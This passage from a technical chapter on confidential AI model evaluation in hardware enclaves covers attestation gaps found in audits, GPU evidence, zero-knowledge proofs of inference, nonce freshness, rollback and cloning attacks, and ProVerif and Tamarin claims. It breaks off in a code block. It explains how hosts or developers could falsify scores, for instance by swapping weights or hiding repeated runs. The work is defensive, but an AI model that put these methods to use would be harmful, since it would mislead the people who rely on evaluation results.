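### Files that arrive after the measurement

The hardware computes m when the software loads. Most large programs read more files afterwards, such as settings, libraries and lists of devices. If x stands for such a file, the enclave computes eval(M, H(x), T, r), and m fixes H but not x. A modeller should treat x as a message from the attacker, since it comes from the host. A proof that leaves out x applies to a different program from the one the enclave runs.

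The security firm Trail of Bits found several such files when it examined WhatsApp's private AI processing, which runs AI features such as message summaries in enclaves so that Meta can't read the messages. The audit took place before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes some of them:

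- The system read environment variables, which are settings passed to a program, after the measurement. An insider could use one called `LD_PRELOAD` to make the program load a malicious library. Meta now allows only safe characters and checks for dangerous variables.
- The measurement did not cover the ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system. The host could add a fake device with access to protected memory. Meta wrote a new bootloader that checks the tables.
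- The client believed the firmware's own report of its security updates. Old firmware with known flaws could lie about this, so the client now takes the update level from AMD's signed certificate.

Meta fixed 16 of the issues completely and four partly before launch, and left eight minor ones with a justification for each.

The flaws in WhatsApp's system could have let someone read messages. In an evaluation, the same flaws would also let the host falsify the score. A malicious library could replace the function that compares answers, and the enclave would then sign a perfect score with the correct m, cM and cT. The result claim would fail even though nobody had stolen a key.

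D and E can put a late file into the measured image. If it's too big, the measured program can contain the file's hash and refuse any other file, which protects the file just as well. Or the enclave can load whatever file it receives and sign the file's hash with the result, but then readers of the result have to check the hash themselves, and some won't.

Akkus and Rimac mostly use signed hashes. Their measured controller records the hashes of the service code and of the code that computes the certified property, so they can extend the service without changing the controller's measurement. This design also leaves a small gap, because the hashed code includes a build file that lists the packages it needs, but the service downloads the packages themselves during the build. If a build file specifies the newest version of a package, two runs with the same code hash can use different software.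 D and E should fix the exact hash of every package in H.

### Code that passes the measurement and is still unsafe

In November 2026, attackers broke into NEAR AI, a company that runs models in enclaves for its customers. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that the company used SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, which has an administrative route for updating the weights that can run incoming data as code. NEAR AI hadn't set a password for SGLang's administrative routes, and a bug in its own software let outside requests reach the weight-updating route. Volunteer reviewers had noticed the missing password in August, but they missed both the route that could run code and the bug that exposed it.

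An evaluation harness built on SGLang would also have this route. Even in normal use, the route would let someone swap the weights after the enclave had compared M with cM. H should therefore have no functions for changing the model, and it should check the copy of M that the GPU will use against cM.

Miller also reports that a breached server at another company, Phala, was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection. Intel's evidence has a field that shows whether the host can debug the enclave. E has to check this field as well as m, because even the right program gives no protection in debug mode.

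### Grading models and graphics processors

Open-ended answers often need a second AI model to grade them. A grading model G that everyone can download is part of H, which should contain G's hash. If E has trained a secret grader, E can include it in T. If a third company owns G and wants to keep it secret, G needs its own commitment in the signed result, and the company becomes a fourth party to the protocol. Song treats text from other models similarly and proposes a separate commitment for each model.

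Calling a grader over the internet would be a mistake. The enclave would have to send the model's answers, and often the questions, to another company, and m wouldn't fix which grader answered.

GPUs do most of the arithmetic, so R also depends on them, and they produce evidence of their own. CENSUS, a security firm, tested this combination on Google's cloud in April 2025, using Intel processors and NVIDIA H100s. The combined attestation method didn't work there yet, so the team linked the two by hand:

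1. The client sends a nonce. The enclave makes a key and a certificate, and puts the nonce and the certificate's hash into the processor's evidence.
2. The client checks this evidence and then connects using that certificate.
3. The enclave checks that the GPU is in confidential mode and out of development mode, and asks the GPU for evidence.
4. The client has NVIDIA's service check the GPU's evidence.

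The GPU's evidence covers its firmware but not the driver, which runs on the main processor, loads the firmware and sets up the encrypted channel. A malicious driver could interfere with that channel, so m has to cover the driver.

An outsider who reads R a month later can't repeat these steps, so it's better for H to check the GPU before it loads M and to stop if the check fails. Any result signed with m then implies that the check succeeded, so the outsider needs only one statement. H must also make sure the evidence comes from the GPU at the other end of its own encrypted channel. Otherwise, the host could relay evidence from a good GPU elsewhere.

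### A proof in place of a signature

Attestation always leaves E trusting the chip's manufacturer. A *zero-knowledge proof* can support nearly the same claim without that trust. It's a piece of data that convinces anyone that its maker knows secret values satisfying certain equations, without revealing the values. For an evaluation, the maker has to know M, rM, T and rT such that

cM = h(<M, rM>), cT = h(<T, rT>) and R = eval(M, H, T, r)

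These are the equations in E's result claim, with the seed added. With a proof, the claim depends on the hash function and the mathematics of the proof system instead of attestation keys, so it no longer needs the exception for stolen keys. It also can't refer to an enclave's run, because there is no enclave. As Song notes about a similar design, a proof shows that the provider has a correct record of the computation, but not which machine did the work.

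South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) already did this in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. They published a test score with a hash of the private weights and a proof that those weights produced the score. They proved the model's answer to each test item and then combined the proofs. In the simplest version, everyone can see the model's answers. A more private version also proves how the score was calculated and reveals nothing else, but then someone has to audit the scoring code, as with an enclave. The models were small, such as an image classifier for handwritten digits and a copy of GPT-2. A language model needed a separate proof for every token.

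Proofs of inference have since become much faster to produce. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and prove that a response came from it. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 proves about 110 tokens a second, and that a proof for 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. According to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), proving takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally, and the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

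At that speed, proving a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each filling 1,024 tokens, would take about 2.6 hours on one GPU. Checking the proofs one after another would take nearly five hours. That's practical for an important evaluation. But Solberg notes that FlashProve by default proves only one token per request, the model's most likely next token, and doesn't check random sampling. This is enough for one-letter answers, but not for a test in which the model reasons for thousands of tokens or works as an agent.

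Solberg's own system, Sable, proves whole replies, including the sampling and the point where the model stops. It takes 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters. However, its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

Both systems replace the model's decimal arithmetic with whole numbers because a proof needs exact equations, so the proved model differs slightly from the original. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of one model chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. The effect on benchmark scores was small, at most 1.6 points on MMLU for two other models. D should commit to the whole-number version, and readers should know that the score is for that version.

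Song's FlashProve-Next avoids the conversion by checking random samples of the original computation. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. This check may be enough to catch a provider who secretly uses a cheaper model, but it is far too loose for a test score, where changing a single token can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

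The more basic difficulty is that whoever makes the proof must have both M and T. South and colleagues kept the weights private but used public test inputs. *NanoZK* (2026), another proof system, hides the weights from an auditor, but the provider sees the auditor's prompts. If D makes the proof, D learns T. A zero-knowledge proof can therefore replace the signature on the result, but not the enclave, which runs M on T while keeping both secret.

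The enclave can also run the prover and release R with both a signature and a proof. An attacker who stole the attestation key before D and E sent their secrets could still obtain M and T, but couldn't forge a proof of a false score. Akkus and Rimac's enclave took about 65 minutes to certify a small model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, without producing a proof. With FlashProve's overhead, an hour of GPU time would become about three days. I expect evaluators to add a proof only when a result's readers don't trust the chip's manufacturer.

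## Freshness of the evidence, the run and the model

A result with a valid signature over m, cM, cT and R can still be out of date. "Freshness" is the usual word for what it lacks, but people use the word for at least four things:

- **Matching:** the evidence contains a value that E chose for this request.
- **Recentness:** the enclave made the evidence after E asked for it.
- **Separate runs:** no two results that E accepts come from the same run.
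- **Currency:** the model behind cM is the one that D's product uses now.

To state these as claims, let `EvalAsks(nE)` record that E has chosen nE and is about to send it, and let `Deploys(cM)` record that D has put the model behind cM into its product. Leaving out the exceptions for stolen keys, the claims are:

```
matching:
  All m y cM cT nD nE #i. EvalSends(<m, y, cM, cT, nD, nE>) @i
    ==> Ex #k. EvalAsks(nE) @k & #k < #i

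recentness:
  All m y cM cT nD nE #i. EvalSends(<m, y, cM, cT, nD, nE>) @i
    ==> Ex #k #j. EvalAsks(nE) @k & #k < #j & #j < #i
          & EnclaveStarts(<m, y, cM, cT, nD, nE>) @j

separate runs:
  All s R #i #j. EvalAccepts(s, R) @i & EvalAccepts(s, R) @j ==> #i = #j

currency:
  All m cM cT R #i. ReaderAccepts(m, cM, cT, R) @i
    ==> Ex #p. Deploys(cM) @p & #p < #i
          & not (Ex c #q. Deploys(c) @q & #p < #q & #q < #i)
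```

A protocol can satisfy some of these and fail others. In the first three cases below, D's product hasn't changed since the test:

| Case | Matching | Recent | Separate runs | Current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and E number their runs, and the host gets the evidence for run 18 two months early | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The enclave picks the nonce, E refuses any nonce it has seen before, and the host shows E evidence it has stored for months | No | No | Yes | Yes |
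| The evidence contains the time instead of a nonce, and the host delivers one result twice within five minutes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| E sends a random nonce and gets a proper result, but D replaced the model last week | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Sardar warns especially about the second case, because an IETF standard describes the nonce only as "usually" coming from outside the machine. A machine that picks its own nonce can prepare evidence in advance, while it is still uncompromised.

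Sasaki and colleagues state two of the four as separate claims in their Tamarin model of PRA-TLS, and Tamarin proved both. One is that the verifier issued the nonce in any evidence it accepts, and the other is that it never accepts the same nonce twice. On their own, these claims would also hold for the numbered runs, since neither restricts when the evidence was made. Another claim in their model, about the order of all the steps, adds that restriction.

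### Nonces, timestamps and epoch identifiers

RFC 9334, the attestation architecture of the IETF, describes three ways to find out whether evidence is recent. They make different assumptions about clocks and memory:

| Method | Who needs a clock | What E has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | Nobody, unless E wants a time limit | Every nonce that is still waiting for an answer |
| Timestamp | The enclave and E, and the clocks have to agree | Nothing, unless E also wants to exclude copies |
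| Epoch identifier | Only the party that hands out the identifiers | The last few identifiers, however many enclaves there are |

A *nonce* requires an extra round trip and shows only that the hardware signed the evidence after E sent the nonce. The values in the evidence may be much older. In the RFC's example, a machine records values when it boots and stores them until it has a network connection. The measurement m is also such a value. An enclave that loaded H in January and then waited has the same m in March as one that has just started, even if someone has tampered with its memory in between. The key k is newer, because H makes it only after the nonces arrive.

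With a *timestamp*, E subtracts the time in the evidence from the time on its own clock and accepts the evidence if the difference is below a threshold. The threshold must allow for the largest possible difference between the two clocks. More seriously, many enclaves have no clock and must get the time from the host. A host that sets the clock two months ahead can obtain evidence in January that looks new in March. If an enclave has a reliable clock that shows a different time from E's, E and the enclave can use a nonce once to measure the difference, then use timestamps after that.

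An *epoch identifier* is a value that a distributor sends to everyone at regular intervals. The enclave puts the latest one in its evidence, and E checks that it is among the last few E has received. *Epoch Markers*, an IETF draft (Fossati, Pan and Bormann, 2025), calls the distributor an "Epoch Bell". This method suits large systems because many machines can share one identifier. But an attacker who delays the identifiers on their way to E can make E treat old ones as recent and accept evidence from before the attacker broke into the machine. Signing the identifiers prevents forgery, and a suitable channel can reveal missing or reordered ones, but according to the RFC neither prevents delays.

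D and E are both online during a run and perform few runs, so nonces suit them well. An outside reader can't send a nonce to an enclave that shut down a month ago, but an epoch identifier in the result evidence would show that the run ended after the distributor issued the identifier. An entry in a public log would show that the result existed by a certain date. The entry would also help if someone stole an attestation key a year later and signed a false result for the old commitments and nonces. Without a record from the time of the run, the reader couldn't tell the false result from a real one.

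WhatsApp's private AI processing originally used none of the three methods. According to Trail of Bits, an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have saved its evidence and TLS keys, then used them to run a fake server anywhere in the world, for as long as they liked, that every connecting client would have trusted. Meta responded by putting the client's TLS nonce into the evidence, which prevents replay attacks but not relay attacks.

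### Why D and E each choose a nonce

In the example protocol, E learns from the nonce nE that the start evidence and the key k are newer than E's request, and D learns the same from nD. Both nonces appear again in the result evidence, so each party can tell this run's result from an earlier one.

Suppose the protocol had only nE and a corrupt E worked with the host. D has already published cM. In January, E chooses nE and gets start evidence for it from a genuine enclave. The host then has until March to extract k through a side channel. In March, E shows D the evidence and presents nE as a new nonce. All of D's checks pass, and D encrypts M with a public key whose private half the attacker has. If the protocol had only nD, a corrupt D could steal T in the same way.

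A nonce therefore protects only the party that chose it, because nobody else knows when it was chosen. A single field can protect both D and E if it contains `h(<nD, nE>)`, since nobody could have computed this hash before both had chosen their nonces. It still wouldn't protect an outside reader, who doesn't know when either nonce was chosen.

### Recent but repeated, or unique but old

Injective agreement excludes replay, but it doesn't make a run recent. Shaikh, Bush and Schneider (2009), in *Specifying authentication using signal events in CSP*, define the two properties separately. Their events are `Begin_Run` for the start of a run, `Running` for the partner's part in it and `Commit` for acceptance. All three contain a value N, such as a nonce. In every trace:

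- recent: `Begin_Run(N)` comes before `Running(N)`, which comes before `Commit(N)`
- injective: `Running(N)` comes before `Commit(N)`, and there are at least as many `Running(N)` as `Commit(N)`

A timestamp ensures recentness but not injectivity. An attacker can deliver the same message many times before the time limit expires, and the recipient may accept it each time. To prevent this, E would have to remember each piece of evidence it accepts until the time limit for that evidence expires.

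When they model timestamps, Shaikh and colleagues make the partner record `Begin_Run` immediately before `Running`, so the two events are in the correct order whatever the protocol does. A proof of recentness in this form depends entirely on the assumption that the recipient uses its clock to reject old messages.

Their analysis of Kerberos, a widely used login system, shows how much the guarantees can vary within one protocol. A client asks a login server for a ticket to a service and includes a nonce, so the client knows that the server's reply is recent and belongs to this request. The service has neither guarantee about the login server, because it accepts the same ticket many times until the ticket expires. It has both guarantees about the client, because the client sends a new timestamp with each request and the service rejects repeats. An evaluation company that showed every client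 the same start evidence for a whole day would be reusing that evidence like a Kerberos ticket.

The opposite failure is a *preplay*, in which the attacker gets an answer before anyone has asked the question. The numbered runs have this problem, but Wilson and colleagues prove that nonces prevent it. Suppose E begins each run by choosing a value, nE, that appears in no earlier event, and E's acceptance contains nE. Injective agreement means that the enclave's event contains nE too, so it must have come after E's choice. Once a modeller has proved injective agreement on data that includes nE, recentness therefore needs no separate proof.

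The theorem covers only events that contain the nonce. D and E publish their commitments before choosing nonces, so a run can be recent even if cM is a year old.

### New evidence from an outdated machine

Firmware is the low-level software that runs a chip, and manufacturers update it to fix flaws. Suppose the host installs an old version with a known flaw and uses the flaw to take over the code that signs evidence. When E's nonce arrives, the compromised firmware signs the nonce together with the expected m. The evidence is a few seconds old and contains the right nonce, but it's worthless because the machine may be running something else. In the formal claims, this attack falls under the exception for stolen attestation keys.

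Trail of Bits mentions published attacks that extract encryption keys from old versions of AMD's firmware. This is why WhatsApp's client now compares the firmware version in AMD's certificate with a minimum version specified in the client's source code.

The minimum firmware version also goes out of date. If researchers break a version on Monday and E updates its minimum on Friday, E will accept worthless evidence for four days. The RFC therefore treats the rules for judging evidence as part of freshness, and notes that the rules or the machine's state can always change just after a check.

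The host can try the same attack with the enclave's own program. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes *software rollback*, in which an attacker reinstalls an outdated program with known flaws to access data that the program encrypted for itself. An old version of H has a different m, so E will reject it as long as E has removed the old measurement from its list.

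### When the product has changed since the test

Nothing inside the enclave can establish that D's product still uses the tested model, because the product runs on other machines. If D's model passes a test in March and D changes the weights in April, a reader in May sees a genuine result for a model that is no longer in use.

D can sign a statement with each release that the product now uses the model behind a certain commitment. This makes D responsible for the statement, but a corrupt D can lie. Users can check the statement only if the product provides evidence of which model it uses. It could run in enclaves whose evidence includes cM, or come with a proof that each answer came from the committed model. Users would still have to send a nonce or make their own request, since otherwise D could show them old evidence.

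If D corrects a spelling mistake in the system prompt, cM changes and the currency claim fails, although the March result is probably still informative. If D committed to the prompt separately, the reader can see that only the prompt changed and decide whether to accept the result.

### The best of 20 runs

Suppose D has the same model tested 20 times on T and publishes only the best score. In the example protocol, E would notice, because E has to sign T again for every run. But D can do this unnoticed if E's software agrees to every request automatically, or if E saves time by uploading T once to an enclave that keeps it for later runs.

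How much D gains depends on how much the score varies. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. On 600 of them, the model always gives the same answer, and on the other 400 it's right half the time. The standard deviation of the number correct is then √(400 × ½ × ½) = 10 questions, or one percentage point. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, with density φ and cumulative distribution Φ, the best of n runs is on average

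∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

standard deviations above the mean. For this test, that gives:

| Runs | Average gain from publishing the best | Chance that the best is at least 2 points above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 2% |
| 5 | 1.2 points | 11% |
| 20 | 1.9 points | 37% |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 90% |

If a customer requires a score of 72 percent and the model's average is 70, D would probably fail an honest test. With 20 secret attempts, D has more than a one in three chance of passing. D can gain even more by submitting 20 slightly different models, because the best score then reflects real differences between them as well as luck.

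All 20 results have valid evidence, new nonces and the right commitments, and H computed each score correctly. The earlier claims can't rule out this *selective reporting*. They only require that something happened before a result that someone accepted, so they place no conditions on the 19 runs that D keeps secret.

To exclude it, the claim has to start from the enclave's runs. There are two ways to do this:

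```
one run per pair of commitments:
  All m y1 d1 e1 R1 y2 d2 e2 R2 cM cT #i #j.
      EnclaveRuns(<m, y1, cM, cT, d1, e1>, R1) @i
    & EnclaveRuns(<m, y2, cM, cT, d2, e2>, R2) @j
    ==> #i = #j

every run logged:
  All m y cM cT nD nE R #i. EnclaveRuns(<m, y, cM, cT, nD, nE>, R) @i
    ==> Ex #j. Logged(cM, cT, y) @j & #j < #i
```

The one-run claim has a loophole. A commitment contains a random number, so D can commit to the same model 20 times and get 20 different values of cM. Comparing the models inside the enclave wouldn't help much, because D could change one unimportant weight. A better version of the claim uses a different variable for the model's commitment in each event, so it allows only one run per test. Since the settings in H fix D's key, each developer gets one run per test.

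Logging is more flexible, because D can repeat a test for good reasons and readers can see how often D did so. The enclave has to log each run before it starts. If it logged only finished runs, the host could stop any run that seemed to be going badly and leave no record of it. The enclave would send cM, cT and `pk(k)` to the log, and wait for a signed receipt containing all three before computing anything. Readers also need to know that the log shows everyone the same entries and never deletes any. The party that runs the log has its own signing key, so the claim needs an exception for theft of that key.

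A reader who finds 20 entries for one published score can ask D for the other 19.

### Memory that the host can't roll back

Both claims require a memory that lasts longer than one run. An enclave loses its memory when it shuts down, so a program that needs to remember something *seals* it, which means encrypting it with a key that only the same program on the same chip can obtain. The host stores the sealed file. It can't read or change the file, but it can keep old copies:

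1. The enclave starts with a sealed file that contains the count 0.
2. It runs the test, gets a score of 69 percent, and seals a new file with the count 1.
3. The host shuts the enclave down and restarts it with the old file.
4. The enclave decrypts the file, finds the count 0, and runs the test again.

In a *state rollback*, the host restores an old sealed file. The file is genuine, so decryption succeeds. Sealing a list of past runs instead of a count doesn't help, because the host can restore an old list just as easily. A formal model should let the attacker supply the sealed file, choosing any version that has ever existed.

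The standard defence is a *monotonic counter*, a number in protected hardware that can only increase. The enclave raises the counter with each run and includes its value in the sealed file. In step 4, the file would contain 0 but the counter would be at 1, so the enclave would refuse to run.

Such counters are hard to find. *CRISP* (2024) reports that Intel offered them on some processors for SGX, its older enclave technology, but that they were too slow and limited to be practical. The counters in TPMs, separate security chips found in many computers, are also slow and wear out quickly. These limits matter for a database that saves its state many times a second, but hardly matter for an evaluation that takes an hour. A bigger problem for evaluations is that SGX has no hardware counters in the cloud, according to *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026). Keyfort, the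 system in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments*, instead provides counters in the trusted software that manages its enclaves.

Crashes are a problem even with a good counter. Suppose the enclave raises the counter to 1 and the power fails before it seals the new file. When it restarts, it finds an old file and a higher counter. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) points out that an enclave can't tell this apart from a rollback. If it refuses to continue, D loses its only run to a power cut, but if it continues, the host can get another attempt by cutting the power.

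Some systems solve this by repeating the interrupted operation after a crash, but this works only if the operation always gives the same output. A language model's answers can vary even with a fixed seed, so the host could keep crashing the enclave until the model gave good answers. It's safer to count an interrupted run as used and let E decide whether to allow another.

A counter also doesn't prevent *cloning*, in which the host runs several copies of the enclave at once. Each hardware counter belongs to one machine, so a host with 20 machines can start 20 enclaves, each with its run counter at zero. Two copies on one machine can cause the same problem if both read the counter before either raises it. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* concludes that a complete defence needs a trusted third party outside the enclave, or a group of machines that jointly fills that role.

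In a confidential evaluation, E can be that third party, because every copy of the enclave needs a new signature from E before it can use T. E then has to keep the count in its own database and never restore it from an old backup. This is enough for E, but not for an outside reader who suspects that E is helping D. That reader needs a log that neither E nor D controls, and the log's operator has to solve the rollback problem too. If several independent organisations keep copies of the log and compare them, one operator can't restore an old version without the others noticing.

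## Which goals a symbolic verifier can express

ProVerif and Tamarin can express most of the goals above as claims about single runs. Expressing the secrecy of a guessable test requires comparing two versions of the protocol, and a few goals fit neither form. In the table, A and B stand for the events that a goal relates. The exceptions for stolen keys would be the same as before.

| Goal | Kind of claim | ProVerif | Tamarin | What the claim leaves out |
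|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker never derives M | Trace | `query attacker(M).` | `not (Ex #j. K(M) @j)` | Altered copies of M, and whatever R contains |
| Injective agreement | Trace | `inj-event(A) ==> inj-event(B)` | A at `#i` implies B at `#j`, and no second A | Whether the agreed code is safe |
| Binding to a connection | Trace | `event(A(ev, q1)) && event(B(ev, q2)) ==> q1 = q2` | The same, with time points | Keys that are easy to guess in practice |
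| R is the score of M on T | Trace | `event(A) ==> event(B) && R = eval(M, H, T)` | The same, with time points | Whether H scores correctly |
| Recent evidence | Trace | Two arrows, or time variables | `#k < #j & #j < #i` | How long anything took |
| One run per test | Trace, with stored state | `event(A)@t1 && event(A)@t2 ==> t1 = t2` | `A @i & A @j ==> #i = #j` | Whether the real counter works |
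| D can't check a guess of T offline | Equivalence | `weaksecret T.` | `diff(T, ~t)` | How many guesses D would need |
| D can't tell T0 from T1 | Equivalence | `noninterf T.` or `choice[T0, T1]` | `diff(T0, T1)` | Message lengths and timing |
| Nothing gets out except R | Equivalence with a condition | `choice` with a `restriction` | `diff`, with equal results built into the model | How much R reveals |
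| R carries at most n bits | Comparison of many runs | None | None | The whole goal |
| Both parties get R or neither does | Liveness | Only in part | Only in part | Whether messages arrive |

### Claims about single runs

The two tools' trace claims look alike, but a claim written for one doesn't always work in the other. Tamarin's claims can require that no event of a certain kind exists. The grammar that Blanchet and colleagues give for ProVerif has "and" and "or" after the arrow but no "not". This hardly matters for injective agreement, because `inj-event` already excludes a second acceptance of the same run. It does matter for the currency claim, which requires that D has deployed nothing else since the tested model. In ProVerif, the modeller can turn that claim round (leaving out the declarations of variables):

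```
event(ReaderAccepts(m, cM, cT, R))@i && event(Deploys(c))@q
  ==> q > i || c = cM
      || (event(Deploys(cM))@p && p > q && i > p)
```

If D deployed a different model before the reader accepted the result, D must have switched back to the tested model before the reader accepted it. A second claim must state that D deployed the tested model at all.

ProVerif can express recentness with two arrows, where s contains nE:

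```
event(EvalSends(s)) ==> (event(EnclaveStarts(s)) ==> event(EvalAsks(nE)))
```

In ProVerif, the second arrow means that the enclave started before E sent the test, and that E had chosen the nonce before the enclave started. If the arrow were an ordinary "if", the claim would be true whenever the enclave never started.

Tamarin has a restriction of its own. According to Tamarin Prover's manual, a claim may contain variables, public constants, pairs and functions that appear in no equation. The functions `h` and `eval` qualify. But `pk` appears in the equation for decryption, so by this rule the earlier claim `weights_secret` isn't in the permitted form, because its exception for temporary keys mentions `pk(k)`. The repair is to have the rule that steals a temporary key record the public half, `Leak('k', pk(k))`, since rules may use any function. The exception then becomes:

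```
(Ex z #u #r. SendsWeights(M, z) @u & Leak('k', z) @r)
```

The one-run claim needs a formal model with memory. Tamarin represents a stored value as a fact that a rule removes and replaces. ProVerif has no variables that outlast a process, so modellers use a private channel as a memory cell. In the ProVerif manual's simplified model of the Yubikey, a small login device, a process receives the current count on such a channel and sends the next one back.

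The claim also has to compare times, not just data. If it concluded only that the two runs had the same public key, it would hold even if one enclave ran the test 20 times with one key. The manual makes the same point about two identical logins.

ProVerif can report false attacks on stored state because its translation ignores how often a step happens. Blanchet and colleagues give the example of a program that encrypts a secret twice with the same key and then decrypts a single message for anyone who asks. ProVerif finds a false attack that uses the decryption step twice. The `[precise]` option removes this false attack by partially tracking repetitions. For the same reason, ProVerif may let a process read an old value of a memory cell again. A state rollback by the host has this effect, so the attack is real if the cell represents a sealed file but false if it represents a monotonic counter.

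Tamarin users face the opposite danger. The manual lists a common restriction called `OnlyOnceV(x)`, which discards every trace in which a step happens twice with the same x. If a modeller attaches `OnlyOnceV(cT)` to the step in which the enclave computes R, Tamarin will prove the one-run claim immediately, because the modeller has assumed it.

### Claims that compare runs

Strong secrecy and resistance to guessing need equivalence claims because no single run can violate them. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain the difference by treating a system as the set T of all its possible runs. A *trace property* P is a set of permitted runs, and a *hyperproperty* H is a set of permitted systems (T and H stand for these sets only in the next few lines):

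- T satisfies the trace property P if T ⊆ P
- T satisfies the hyperproperty H if T ∈ H

Removing runs from a system can't make a trace property false, since any subset of T is still a subset of P, but it can make a hyperproperty false. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a program prints 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing unpredictably among the three. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If only the runs that print the secret bit are kept, the system always reveals the secret, even though each of those runs was harmless in the original system.

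This is also why inspecting one run can't reveal the leak. If the secret bit is 1 and the program prints 1, the run looks the same whether the program copied the secret or happened to pick 1. Finding the leak requires considering what the program would have done if the secret had been 0.

One of the definitions Clarkson and Schneider discuss, observational determinism, makes the comparison explicit:

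for all runs t and t′ in T: if t and t′ start alike to an outsider, then they look alike throughout

E's strong secrecy is similar, with D as the outsider and two runs that differ only in the test. All the information-flow policies that Clarkson and Schneider examined are hyperproperties, not trace properties.

### Stricter than necessary

Proving that two arbitrary protocols look alike is hard, so ProVerif and Tamarin prove something stricter. The modeller writes one protocol in which some terms have two values, using `choice` in ProVerif or `diff` in Tamarin. The tool then checks that the two versions can always take the same step, which is called *diff-equivalence*. In ProVerif, every test must take the same branch in both versions, and every decryption must succeed in both or fail in both. In Tamarin, any rule that can run in one version must be able to run in the other.

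Diff-equivalence can fail even when an outsider can't tell the two versions apart. Under the release agreement described earlier, all errors produce the same fixed message. Suppose H checks the test against a list of public questions and sends that message whether it finds a match or fails later. If T0 is on the list and T1 isn't, diff-equivalence fails because the two versions take different branches, even though both send the same message. ProVerif tries to avoid such false attacks by moving the check inside a term, so that both versions follow one path. A Tamarin user who wrote the two branches as separate rules would have to merge them by hand.

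An anonymous leaderboard causes a different false attack. Suppose E publishes two scores without names, and the goal is that nobody can tell which developer got which. In one version D scores 70 and a rival scores 60, and in the other the scores are swapped. The published list is the same in both, but the tool compares D's process across the two versions and reports an attack because D's score differs. Voting protocols have this problem too. ProVerif addresses it with a synchronisation point, where all the processes wait for each other and the tool may swap their data in one version.

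Because of such cases, ProVerif never reports an equivalence as false. It prints "cannot be proved" and, if it can find one, a trace up to the step where the two versions diverge. The modeller then has to judge whether an outsider could notice the difference.

A ProVerif file that contains `choice` can't contain ordinary queries, so checking all of E's goals takes several files. Blanchet and colleagues suggest generating them from one master file, which prevents a modeller from correcting the protocol in one file and forgetting the others.

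### Secrecy of everything except the result

Secrecy up to a permitted release is the borderline case, because the two versions have to look alike only if they give equal results. ProVerif can express this condition with a *restriction*, which tells the tool to ignore some runs. In an equivalence proof, a restriction applies to pairs of runs, one from each version, and may compare their values. Suppose D's process contains `choice[M0, M1]` and the enclave records `Released(R)` just before it sends R. The condition is then:

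```
restriction r0: bitstring, r1: bitstring;
  event(Released(choice[r0, r1])) ==> r0 = r1.
```

ProVerif now checks only pairs of runs with equal results. However, if `eval` has no equations, `eval(M0, H, T)` and `eval(M1, H, T)` are different terms whenever M0 and M1 differ, so the restriction discards every pair of runs that produces a result. ProVerif could then report success even if the enclave published the weights immediately afterwards.

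To avoid this, the modeller can declare M0, M1, H and a test T0 as constants and make the two models score the same on that test:

```
equation eval(M0, H, T0) = eval(M1, H, T0).
```

The restriction then keeps runs on T0. If a corrupt E submits a test on which the models score differently, the restriction discards that run, as the goal permits. Making the two models agree on every test would be simpler and need no restriction, but it would miss the leak when an enclave secretly runs a second test and publishes that score too, because both models would get the same score. Like the example protocol, this encoding is untested.

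Tamarin's restrictions work differently. *Restrictions in diff-mode* (Agrawal, 2025), a thread on the Tamarin mailing list, describes a small protocol in which one party encrypts a message and another handles it. A restriction allows the second party to handle only m0 or m1. Tamarin reports an attack in which the attacker supplies m0 for the left version and some other message for the right. Only the left version satisfies the restriction and continues, and Tamarin counts this as a way to tell the two versions apart. A comparable model in ProVerif passes.

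Felix Linker replied that Tamarin's result was correct, because an attacker can observe that a protocol has stopped, and suggested applying the restriction earlier. Agrawal objected that this would misrepresent the assumption, which concerned the second party. This is one user's experience, but it fits the ProVerif manual's account of restrictions on pairs of runs. Agrawal's objection is justified for a confidential evaluation, because a real enclave doesn't stop when two imaginary models would have scored differently. An attack that relies on the enclave stopping is therefore an artefact.

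Linker's advice still helps here. E's test is normally the same term in both versions, so a restriction that limits it to T0 at the start of the run has the same effect on both. The equation for T0 then makes the results equal. However, the proof does not cover an evaluator who chooses other tests, even ones on which the two models would score the same. Under the manual's rule, Tamarin's claims also cannot include `eval` once it has an equation, so the result integrity claim needs a separate file.

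Another way, available in both tools, is to replace `eval(M, H, T)` with a value that the attacker supplies, so that both versions release the same R. A proof then shows that the protocol's other messages reveal nothing beyond R. The result in this formal model doesn't depend on the secrets, so the formal model is useless for any other goal.

### What the symbol `eval` hides

All of these claims represent the evaluation as a single function symbol, usually without equations. For secrecy, this assumption is as strong as treating the whole evaluation as a hash function.

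The ProVerif manual discusses a similar choice for message authentication codes, short values that protect a message against changes. If the formal model gives the code no equations, it behaves like an ideal hash and hides the message. Real codes need only be hard to forge, so the manual suggests adding a function with which the attacker can read the message from the code. A modeller can do the same for a harness that copies the weights into the score:

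```
fun eval(bitstring, bitstring, bitstring): bitstring.
const leaky: bitstring.
reduc forall m: bitstring, t: bitstring;
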